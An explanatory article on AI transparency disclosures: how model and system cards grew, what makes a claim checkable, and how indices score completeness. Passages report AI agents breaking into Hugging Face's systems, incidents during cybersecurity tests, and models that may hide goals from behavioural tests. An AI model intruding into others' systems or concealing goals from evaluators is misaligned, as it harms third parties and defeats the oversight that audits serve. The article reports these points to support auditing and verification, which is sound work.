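# Do company AI transparency disclosures contain checkable claims?

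## The documents AI companies publish about their systems

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence publish documents about what their systems do, how they tested them and what risks they see. The best known are model cards and system cards, which usually come out with a new model. Others include safety frameworks, risk reports, summaries of training data, and the notices and annual-report passages in which ordinary businesses describe their own use of AI. The practice grew out of a 2018 proposal by researchers, and developers adopted it voluntarily. The European Union and some US states have since made parts of it compulsory.

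An AI model is a program that has learned from data to produce output, such as text, an image or a score. The organisation that builds it is the *developer*, or "provider" in EU law. An organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services is a *deployer*. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the bank is the deployer and the organisation that trained the chatbot's model is the developer. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, builds models and runs ChatGPT on them.

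The EU's AI Act also uses the term *general-purpose AI models* for models that can perform many different tasks, usually the large language models behind chatbots. The Act attaches duties to this label, and developers now identify themselves as providers of such models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the American company Anthropic names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its general-purpose AI models in the European Economic Area.

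### Model cards and datasheets

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a one- to two-page record called a model card. Most of the team worked at Google, and they had recent failures in mind. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face. She and others later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The documentation for such products, if there was any, gave buyers little warning of these failures.

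The proposed card had nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that might change performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important section was the quantitative analyses. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results split by group, and by combinations such as age and sex, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for some people. They wrote two demonstration cards, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that flags toxic comments.

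The developer writes the model card. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that its readers would include engineers, buyers, policymakers and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use it to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that the format serves practitioners and regulators better than those affected. Mitchell and colleagues' proposal was voluntary and gave developers considerable discretion. According to its template, a description of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and the proposal does not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques.

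Most of the numbers in a card today are benchmark scores. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, from June 2024, reports that the new model correctly answered 59.4% of the questions on one version of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. Claude 3 Opus, the company's previous best model, scored 50.4%.

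A datasheet for datasets, or data card, does a similar job for the data. The people who build a dataset normally write its datasheet for others who may train or test models on it, and they do so voluntarily. They explain why they assembled the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it and what they recommend using it for. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a set of criteria for open releases, treats the data card as a separate item from the model card, to help later users spot biases. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review of these documents by a US Commerce Department agency, gives the example of BigScience, the research project behind the language model BLOOMZ. BigScience published a short model card alongside a detailed dataset card listing the specific sources of the training data.

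### System cards

Companies usually release a model with filters, usage rules and monitoring, and often combine it with other models, so a document about the model alone doesn't describe the whole product. When Meta introduced what it called system cards in 2022, it pointed out that the same kind of image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another. A card for the classifier would describe neither product. NTIA noted in March 2024 that Google had published a model card for PaLM 2 but no such document for Bard, the chatbot that ran on it.

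The developer writes the system card, usually for release day, and covers the model, its safeguards, its tests and the decision to deploy it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a long web page, reports how well the model resists users who try to trick it into harmful answers, what protections apply to users under 18, and what controls OpenAI placed on its own staff's use of the model before release. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026, amended it on three later dates that month, and added appendices for two more models and for a new product called dots.

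Developers first published system cards voluntarily. California law now requires developers of the most advanced models to publish some of the same information. Readers of system cards include business customers, safety researchers, officials, reporters, and software testers who want to see how others test.

### Safety frameworks and risk reports

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The developer names the capabilities it worries about, sets thresholds for them, and states what it will do if a model crosses one. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

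The GPT-6 Astra card shows such a policy in use. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability in its framework. According to OpenAI, a model at that level, given suitable tools and access, can find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. The framework then required safeguards even for use inside the company, and OpenAI says it encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them and monitored what the model did.

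Governments, researchers and other developers are the main readers of these documents. Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and some also made public pledges to governments. In 2024, for example, Anthropic cited commitments to the White House, the G7 and a summit in Seoul to test major models before release. The law now requires part of what was voluntary. Anthropic has a second document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

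In a risk report, a developer applies its framework and argues for an overall judgement of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic publishes risk reports periodically, and each system card in between explains how the new model changes the analysis. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, refers readers to a risk report from August. Anthropic had raised its estimate of alignment risk, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions with catastrophic results, from "very low" to "low", citing the recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

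"Transparency report" is a looser term. When NTIA was writing, EU law already required large digital platforms to publish reports by that name, and one respondent to the agency wanted the AI industry to publish them too.

### Training-data summaries

A training-data summary is a developer's public description of the data used to train a model. Its likely readers include authors and publishers who want to know whether a company used their work, and researchers looking for the source of a model's faults. EU and Californian law now require these summaries. In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for an early version of the EU requirement, which would have made developers publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

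Before these laws, developers usually put whatever they chose to disclose about data in the model card, and the amount could change from one model to the next. In its March 2023 card for LLaMA, Meta listed the share of data from each source, including 67% from CCNet and 15% from C4, both large collections of web text, and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, four months later, Meta said only that it used a "new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI described the data in one sentence, saying that it trained the model on diverse datasets and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information.

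### What deployers publish

Far more companies use AI than build it, and the two groups publish quite different disclosures. Some companies that use AI publish notices telling customers where a product uses it. Twilio, which sells communications software, designed labels called "AI Nutrition Facts", named after the panels on American food packaging, to present this information in a short standard form. Companies publish some notices by choice and others because a law requires them.

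Listed companies also write about AI in their annual reports to investors. Securities law requires these reports, but companies choose much of the wording about AI. US filings go into EDGAR, a public database run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. NTIA pointed to EDGAR as a model for how government might collect AI disclosures. It wanted deployers to report their use of AI, the outputs of their systems and any harmful incidents.

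### How system cards have grown

The 2018 proposal envisaged a page or two. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), by the software tester James Lyndsay, compares the six pages of assessment that Anthropic published for Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with the more than 200 pages for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, came two months later. It is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, a review posted soon after the release.

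Both page counts hold up, with qualifications. The 2024 document has six pages of text and two of references, but it is only a supplement. Anthropic considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet an evolution of an existing family and added the new results to its *Claude 3 Model Card*, so readers in 2024 had more than those six pages to read. The copy of the 2026 card that Anthropic revised on 25 June ends on page 317, two pages short of the count. Edits after publication may explain the difference.

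Growth has also gone into reverse since. The September 2026 card for the next version of the model has 212 pages. The tables of contents show where the pages went:

| Part of the card | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, contents and introduction | 14 | 13 |
| Tests under the safety framework | 42 | 31 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 14 |
| Responses to harmful requests, child safety, bias | 18 | 18 |
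| Safety when the model acts as an agent | 11 | 13 |
| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| Capabilities, mainly benchmarks | 56 | 40 |
| Appendix | 11 | 7 |
| Total pages | 317 | 212 |

The alignment chapter, which covers whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends, accounts for two thirds of the reduction. All the safety material in the 2024 supplement took up one page.

Length is a poor guide to how much a company has disclosed on every topic. The added pages report tests, while the account of the training data fills less than a page in both 2026 cards. Both describe the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, other datasets and synthetic data. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card that followed in November, found no meaningful difference between that card's training summary and the earlier ones. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!*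 drew on the June card's account of safeguards but listed the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

### Who relies on them

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card partly to help organisations decide whether to adopt a model, and on the day a model is released, buyers have few other sources of information about it. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, told NTIA that model cards and datasheets could give regulators a starting point for investigations. Journalists also work from these documents, under time pressure. The day after OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card, The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported that the model met OpenAI's own Critical threshold. The article also repeated the company's description of the model as its most intelligent and aligned system to date.

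Developers also rely on each other's documents. When Anthropic compares Claude with a competitor's model, it generally takes the competitor's scores from that company's published results or from public leaderboards, though it sometimes runs the tests itself. A score that a company reports for its own model can therefore appear in a rival's card.

In most cases, the company that describes the product has also assessed it. Anthropic states in its September 2026 card that most of the evaluations were "run in-house". Outside groups contributed, including METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, but Anthropic set the thresholds in its own policy and decided whether the results had crossed them. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, based partly on a simulation on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks. In that simulation, the new model drew about half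 as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

Honest companies make mistakes in these documents. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its account of how it had graded one benchmark. The original account described a change that Anthropic had not yet made when it ran the published tests. On 22 September, nineteen days after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replaced the model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

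## What makes a claim checkable

A long disclosure can still give readers little to test. By 2020, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues, a group that included academics and AI company staff, wanted developers to make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements whose likely truth people can assess with evidence and arguments. A statement is falsifiable if some possible finding would contradict it.

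"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists claims of the kind developers make. One is "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified." An inspector with access could check this by comparing the company's handling of data with its written protocol. Another is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which no inspector could verify because people disagree about what those interests are.

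### The conditions

Brundage and colleagues complained that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess with the little information companies make public. That sentence describes two faults, one in the wording and one in the access to evidence. A checkable claim has neither. It is specific enough for someone to show it false, and a particular kind of checker, such as a customer or an auditor, can reach the evidence. In practice this comes to five conditions:

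- The claim names the exact system and version.
- It says what the company measured or did.
- It gives the method.
- It implies a result that would show it false.
- It rests on evidence that an identified kind of checker can reach.

The version matters because companies update models, and a test of this month's model is weak evidence about a claim made for last month's. The description of the system should also cover its safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, points out that a result with safeguards switched on reflects the model and its filters together, and readers may wrongly credit the model alone. Samadi also wants companies to state what they are comparing the model with. Readers can't interpret "more persuasive" without knowing whether the comparison is with an older model or a human writer.

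*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) includes a test for screening statements about science that also works for the fourth condition. A statement passes if a third party could decide yes or no without guessing. Statements that use words such as "good", "strong" or "effective" fail unless they include a measurable criterion.

A claim that a system is safe should also state which threat it addresses and what decision follows from it, according to Samadi (2026) in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) similarly says that outside reviewers need to know what decision a claim supports before they can judge whether the evidence is good enough.

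### Specific, reproducible, verified, true

A claim can be specific without being checkable, though people often treat the two words as synonyms. OpenAI's figure for how often GPT-6 Astra drew misbehaviour flags on internal coding tasks is specific, and an auditor inside OpenAI could check it, but the public can't because it has neither the tasks nor the flags.

A result is reproducible if someone can repeat the procedure and get the same answer. Some claims are checkable even though they describe events that nobody can repeat. If a company says it deleted a dataset on 3 March, an auditor can check that against the deletion logs. A reproducible result can also be wrong. For example, anyone who had copied OpenAI's misconfigured HealthBench setup would probably have got the same wrong scores.

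A verified claim is one that somebody other than its author has checked and found true. On release day, most benchmark scores that outsiders could rerun are checkable but not yet verified. Verification can fail if a dishonest company gives the checker false evidence. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answered an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Whether the auditor caught the substitution depended largely on how much access the auditor had to the model's internals.

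Finally, a claim can be true even if nobody can check it. For example, a company may sincerely say that its engineers worry about safety. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) call a safety claim "fragile" when independent parties cannot reproducibly check it, or when the evidence does not support the conclusion. They add that a fragile claim may still be true and useful, but that people give it more weight than its evidence warrants.

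### Who could check which claims

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) examined 56 safety claims from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 to see which ones an outsider could test by prompting the model. Twenty-seven could not be tested this way. Eighteen of these concerned behaviour that outsiders cannot observe or a testing process they cannot repeat, and six concerned a single component, such as a filter, in isolation. Only three were untestable because no prompt could settle them objectively. Most of the 27 were therefore untestable because outsiders lacked access, and someone with more access might be able to check them.

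How much access a checker needs depends on the kind of claim:

| Kind of claim | The public | An auditor with access | A regulator with legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured result | Yes, if the model and the test are available | Yes | Yes |
| Fact about data or computing power | Rarely | Yes, from training records | Yes |
| Internal process | Rarely | Partly, from logs and interviews | Yes, including records the company would rather keep back |
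| Promise about the future | Once it falls due, if the outcome is public | Once it falls due | Once it falls due |
| Claim of absence | Only the search, if the company describes it | The search, and some signs inside the model | The same as an auditor |

Measured results are the easiest claims for the public to check, though many are harder to check than they look. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful prompts on a named benchmark. To check it, an outsider needs the prompts, the scoring rules and the exact version of the model, but developers typically withhold the prompts and the instructions to graders. Outsiders also need computing power and enough queries to the model. In one of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, where simulated auditors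 estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people, these resources mattered more than access to the model's internals.

The public cannot check most claims about what went into a model. Anyone can examine C4, one of the web datasets used to train LLaMA, but the public cannot confirm the figure Meta gave for C4's share of the training data. An auditor could confirm it with the right records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what an auditor would request, including logs of computing use to compare with the amount the company declared.

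The same list includes interviewing staff about how procedures work in practice, which is often the only way to check a claim about an internal process. OpenAI's statement that it encrypted copies of GPT-6 Astra and restricted access to them is one such claim. But an auditor usually sees only what the company has agreed to show. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information from their report. Checking a claim such as "we have reported every serious incident" therefore requires a regulator, because it involves looking for records that the company may not want to hand over.

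A company's promise can't be checked on the day it is made. "We will publish the results by 1 March" can be checked on 1 March, but "we will continue to invest in safety" has no deadline at which to check it. Before a promise is due, an auditor can check whether the company has assigned staff and money to fulfilling it, and Brundage and colleagues suggest looking at incentives, such as a legally binding commitment, as evidence of what the company will do.

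Claims of absence are the hardest to check. "We found no evidence of hidden goals" reports on a search, and a checker can examine how thorough the search was, but "The model has no hidden goals" is a much larger claim. Tests of behaviour can show that a model has some ability or tendency, but Seth and Sankarapu argue that they cannot show that it lacks one, because a model that hides a goal during testing leaves the same record as a model without the goal. Access to the model's internals helps. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which detectors trained on internal signals caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones, but they do not think such methods are mature enough to settle the question. In Goyal and colleagues' tests, more access did not always help auditors to spot kinds of lie they had not trained on. So for now, even a regulator could not confirm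 that a model has no hidden goals. Moshood and colleagues allowed for this kind of limit by reporting "no counterexample observed" when a claim survived their tests, rather than calling it verified.

More legal power does not give a complete view of an AI system either. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a company's own teams have the deepest technical access, but that users and outside researchers often see behaviour that never came up in controlled tests.

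### An invented example

Suppose a company sells a model that reads invoices, and its website says, "Our model was rigorously tested and is highly accurate." The company and all the figures below are invented.

"Our model" could mean any version the company has sold. The company should name the version, for example InvoiceReader 2.1, and give the date it went on sale.

The sentence also leaves out which task the model is accurate at. Reading a supplier's name is a different task from reading the amount due. Suppose the company tested the model on reading the amount due.

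The company uses the phrase "rigorously tested" instead of describing its method. It needs to say how many invoices it used, where they came from, how many attempts the model had at each and what counted as correct. Those details would make the word "rigorously" unnecessary, because readers could judge the rigour for themselves.

A company could call a model "highly accurate" whether it gets 99% or 80% right, so the claim is too vague to check. Giving a figure would make it checkable, along with a margin to allow for slightly different results if the test is repeated.

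Last comes the evidence. If the company keeps the invoices to itself, everything above is specific and customers still cannot check it. Here is a version that passes:

> InvoiceReader 2.1, on sale since 4 May 2026, read the amount due correctly on 1,924 of the 2,000 invoices (96.2%) in our public test set. We ran it once on each invoice with default settings and counted only exact matches. The invoices, the correct answers, the model's answers and the scoring program are on our website. Version 2.1 will stay on sale until May 2027. If a repeat of this test gets fewer than 1,900 right, the figure is wrong and we will withdraw it.

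Any customer could now show that the claim was wrong, if it was. If the invoices were confidential, the company could let an auditor repeat the test and disclose that it had done so. An auditor could then check the claim, and customers would depend on the auditor's report. Either way, a buyer could not infer from the claim how well the model would do on handwritten invoices, since a sound measurement may not support a broad conclusion.

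### The case for demanding checkable claims

Brundage and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting such claims. People whom AI affects ought to be able to scrutinise what developers say, buyers and governments can raise their standards once they can test claims, and developers who cannot check on one another may cut corners for fear that their rivals already do. Economists who study communication offer a more general argument, which goes in four steps:

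1. Outsiders rely on what companies disclose.
2. A claim that nobody can test costs nothing to make.
3. Such a claim therefore cannot separate careful companies from careless ones.
4. A testable claim can.

Outsiders can also learn about an AI product by trying it, and employees sometimes reveal what a company would rather hide. But trying the product teaches people less than one might expect. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), participants chose over ten rounds whether to hand tasks to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Without any disclosure, participants learned only a little from experience. They used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when bad systems were common. Participants who saw each system's accuracy avoided most of the bad ones, even though they had no information about a second aspect of quality.

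Whistleblowing works alongside checkable claims and doesn't replace them. Employees may know things that no auditor would find, but their reports do the most good when the company has said something definite. An engineer can contradict "we encrypted every copy of the model" much more easily than "we take security seriously". Brundage and colleagues treat safe channels for employees' concerns as one of the foundations of verification.

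The second step leaves out reputation, but an untestable statement puts little of a company's reputation at risk. People who catch a company lying will not believe it next time, but they have to be able to catch it. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows how someone can become credible by consistently providing accurate information, which requires the audience to learn eventually whether the information was accurate. No later event would expose "we care deeply about safety" as false, so the company risks little by saying it. Sobel's theory also covers situations in which someone benefits from deceiving people who trust them, even at the expense of a good reputation, and a developer might face one just before an important release.

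The third step is too strong. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, study statements that don't directly affect the speaker's payoff, using a job applicant called Sally who knows her own ability. In one version, a low-ability Sally would be miserable in a demanding job, which is worth 0 to her, while an easy job is worth 1. She therefore tells the truth, and the employer can believe her. In another version, the demanding job pays better and is worth 2 to her whatever her ability. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing. Whether cheap talk carries information depends on how far the speaker and listener want the same thing.

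A developer has little reason to lie about how badly its model handles Welsh, because disappointed Welsh customers would complain. It has more reason to lie about being safe or careful, since every developer wants people to believe that. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made this problem worse, because a company can now produce sophisticated technical prose at almost no cost, whatever its real abilities. Sincerity doesn't solve the problem either. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) observes that published ethical principles may be useless as a guide to a company's conduct if nothing inside the company makes it follow them.

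Audiences may eventually stop listening to claims that any firm could make. *Markets for Rhetorical Services* describes American tonic sellers such as Dr. Shoop, whose pamphlets brought in customers until the public realised that any firm could make fantastic claims. Scepticism grew until the advertising market essentially collapsed, presumably hurting honest sellers too.

Testable statements should be more reliable than untestable ones because false ones can be exposed. Suppose a false claim is worth G to a careless company if people believe it, the chance of exposure is p, and exposure would cost the company L. The company gains from lying when G is greater than p × L. For an untestable claim, p is zero, so the company always gains from lying. Making a claim testable raises p, which is little risk to a careful company because its claim is true. But p also depends on whether anyone checks.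 If nobody reruns a test, a company can lie about the result with almost as little risk as if the claim were untestable.

Companies can also say nothing, but in theory readers should take silence as a sign of low quality. Suppose companies can prove their quality on a scale from 1 to 5. The 5s will disclose. The 4s are then the best of the silent companies, so they will disclose too, to avoid being lumped in with the rest, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested it in a laboratory over 45 rounds. One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players who saw low numbers often stayed silent, and this worked because the guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Guesses improved when the experimenters told people how often players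 with each number had disclosed it. Readers of AI documents would similarly need a way to see which companies have left a question unanswered.

A company can also fill a document with checkable but trivial claims, such as exact scores on easy tests, and say nothing about the dangerous abilities that readers care about. The conditions above do not prevent this because they apply to one claim at a time, so somebody other than the company has to choose the questions. Demanding checkable claims too strictly could also make disclosures worse. Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims cannot be verified, and a company might leave those out. Vishwarupe and colleagues have a sensible rule for research papers that would also suit company documents. If the evidence is too dangerous to publish, the authors should show it to reviewers in confidence. If they cannot, they may keep the statement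 as context but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

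## How complete the published documents are

Researchers measure completeness by listing the topics a good document should cover and giving a point for each one they find in what the company has published. A document that covers 12 of 20 topics scores 60%. Because outsiders choose the topics, this is one way to stop a company from filling its documents with trivial facts.

A document's completeness score depends heavily on what the researchers put on the checklist, where they look, how much a company must write to earn a point, and who does the marking. For example, under a lenient standard, any model card with a heading called "Evaluation" earns the point for evaluation, while under a stricter one the card must name the benchmarks and give the scores.

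### Model cards on Hugging Face

The largest study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), applied a lenient standard, using keywords to detect the sections of model cards on Hugging Face, where developers of all sizes share their models. In October 2022 the site hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a card. The paper reports this share as 44.2%, but the counts give 42.8%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

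| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even these figures overstate how complete the cards are. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in each section by topic and found evaluation results in only 26.9% of the evaluation sections, so only about 4% of all cards had a result to check under that heading. Tools for building models had automatically generated 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections from a fixed template. An automatic emissions figure may be useful, but it is little evidence of how carefully the developer documented the model.

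Model cards look even less complete when compared with a longer list of requirements. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 43 requirements, compiled mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Five cards came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and together they met 13 of the requirements. The other five, for popular models, met 11. All ten described the quality of the data, training or results, but only one reported an audit and none mentioned a certificate of compliance. Ten cards are a small sample, and some of the requirements, such as explaining how a model could benefit the environment, would be irrelevant to many models.

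Readers can also have trouble finding a topic that a card does cover. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) collected 947 different section names from 100 Hugging Face cards and the documents for five leading models. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, evaluation under 52, and even licences under eight. A keyword search will miss some of these labels, so Liang and colleagues' counts for Hugging Face may be a little low.

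### The largest developers

For the biggest companies, the best-known measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford University has published since 2023. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose AI model".) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using one flagship model from each. Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

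The team contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write reports on themselves. The team compiled reports for six others from the companies' publications. Two people scored each item separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then had a week to respond with corrections or new information.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Who wrote the report | Can anyone download the model? |
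|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Yes |
| Writer | 72 | Company | No |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Yes |
| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | No |
| Google | 41 | Company | No |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | No |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | No |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Yes |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Yes |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Yes |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | No |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | No |
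| xAI | 14 | Index team | No |

The paper contains two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). The table uses the higher ones, which fit the published average of 40.69.

Large developers are most secretive about training, the topic that Hugging Face cards cover best. On average, the 13 developers earned 15% of the points for the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, and eight earned none. They averaged 26% for computing power. Listing the settings of a small training run reveals little, whereas a large company may be fighting copyright suits over its data and may regard its computing resources as a competitive advantage. Disclosure is still possible, since IBM earned every point for what went into its model. Companies did much better on routine matters, and all 13 published terms of use and a log of changes.

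The companies also disclosed little about what happens after release, earning 25% of the points for usage data and 29% for impact. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) focuses on this period. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations, a slightly different group from the index's. *Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) says the nonprofit divided four practices into 19 processes. It rated the leading organisations' progress as "significant" in sharing usage information and "moderate" in publishing research on social effects, reporting incidents and sharing user feedback. It rated the rest of the field's progress in reporting incidents as "limited". Their rating for sharing usage information is unclear because the summary gives "limited" in one table and "moderate" in another.

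Partnership on AI found that the public now knows more than ever about what people use AI for and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. Its ratings measure change, so an organisation could make significant progress and still disclose very little.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that academics and nonprofits covered bias, harmful content and uneven performance more broadly and rigorously than developers did. But only the developers know where their data came from, what training cost and who did the content moderation. Interviews for the study suggested that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell a product or regulation requires them.

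### Did transparency fall in 2025?

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index gave ten companies an average of 37 out of 100 in October 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 it fell to about 41. Part of that fall comes from changes in the measurement, but Stanford HAI's announcement of the 2025 results, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) both treat it as a fall in transparency.

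Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones and changed, split or merged the rest. It also made the requirements stricter. Previously, a company could earn a point by clearly describing several capabilities, even in very general terms. In 2025, it had to list the capabilities it had specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves.

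The group of companies also changed. xAI, Midjourney, DeepSeek and Alibaba entered the index and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

Companies also became less likely to write their own reports. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies that the team contacted submitted reports in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. In the 2025 edition, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the others averaged 25. Part of this gap probably exists because secretive companies are less willing to take part. But a company that writes its own report can also add facts that it has never published before. Such additions helped raise scores in 2024, when the team first asked companies for reports.

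Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), but gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider but later stopped naming one. Meta had said that it trained on 16,000 chips of a particular type, but for its newer model it gave the chip type and total hours without the number of chips. These comparisons are better evidence of a decline than the averages, but they are only examples.

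By early December 2026 the team had not published a 2026 edition. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published their paper on the 2025 edition in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, so some citations are dated 2026. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an October audit by other researchers, applied 24 indicators from the 2025 list to disclosures about the main phase of training for 41 model releases or groups of releases.

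### Other lists give other scores

Mamirov and colleagues also built a scorecard, but weighted it differently. They gave 25% of the marks to safety evaluation and 20% to critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Training data and basic model details got 15% each, intended use 10%, inputs and outputs 6%, hardware, software and energy 5%, and risk mitigations 4%.

For each item, a search service collected public documents, and three language models independently labelled the coverage "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The majority label determined the item's score. Scoring 50 models this way cost less than $3, so anyone could repeat it often. Most providers scored below 60%. They lost the most points on tests for deception, 148 of the 200 available across all the models.

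xAI was among the best performers, at about 80%, yet it tied for last place in the Stanford index with 14. Some of this difference may be real. xAI's documents for Grok 4.1, which Mamirov and colleagues reviewed, dealt at length with refusals, adversarial attacks and dangerous uses. For the earlier Grok 3, the model in the Stanford index, xAI earned no points on risks. But the lists differ as well. The Stanford team gave many of its points for subjects such as data workers' pay, energy use and government contracts, which carry little or no weight in the other scorecard.

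Using language models as judges may also have raised some scores. Wan and colleagues tried using an AI agent to help research six companies. For the average company, it found extra material on 13 indicators and missed material on eight. It also returned passages that only looked relevant, and the team needed expertise to spot them. Mamirov and colleagues' system is fully automated, so it could have given marks for passages like these.

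*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, has a third list, with 21 documentation questions based on the EU AI Act. The 39 models averaged 64.1%. Apertus 70B, which its Swiss developers designed with the Act in mind, scored highest, at 90.5%. Two OpenAI models that anyone can download scored 74%, about twice what the company got for o3 in the Stanford index. Calling a company "74% transparent" therefore means little without specifying the list of questions and the model.

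### Tests that outsiders could repeat

Four of the Stanford indicators come closest to measuring whether claims are checkable. Three of them concern whether outsiders could reproduce a company's tests of its model's capabilities, its risks, and the measures meant to reduce those risks. Earlier editions had no clear standard for this. Since 2025, a company has had to publish the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests in order to meet these three indicators.

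| What the company tested | Companies that published results | Companies that published code and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 of 13 | 2 (AI21 Labs and IBM) |
| Risks | 4 of 13 | 1 (IBM) |
| Effect of mitigations | 3 of 13 | 0 |

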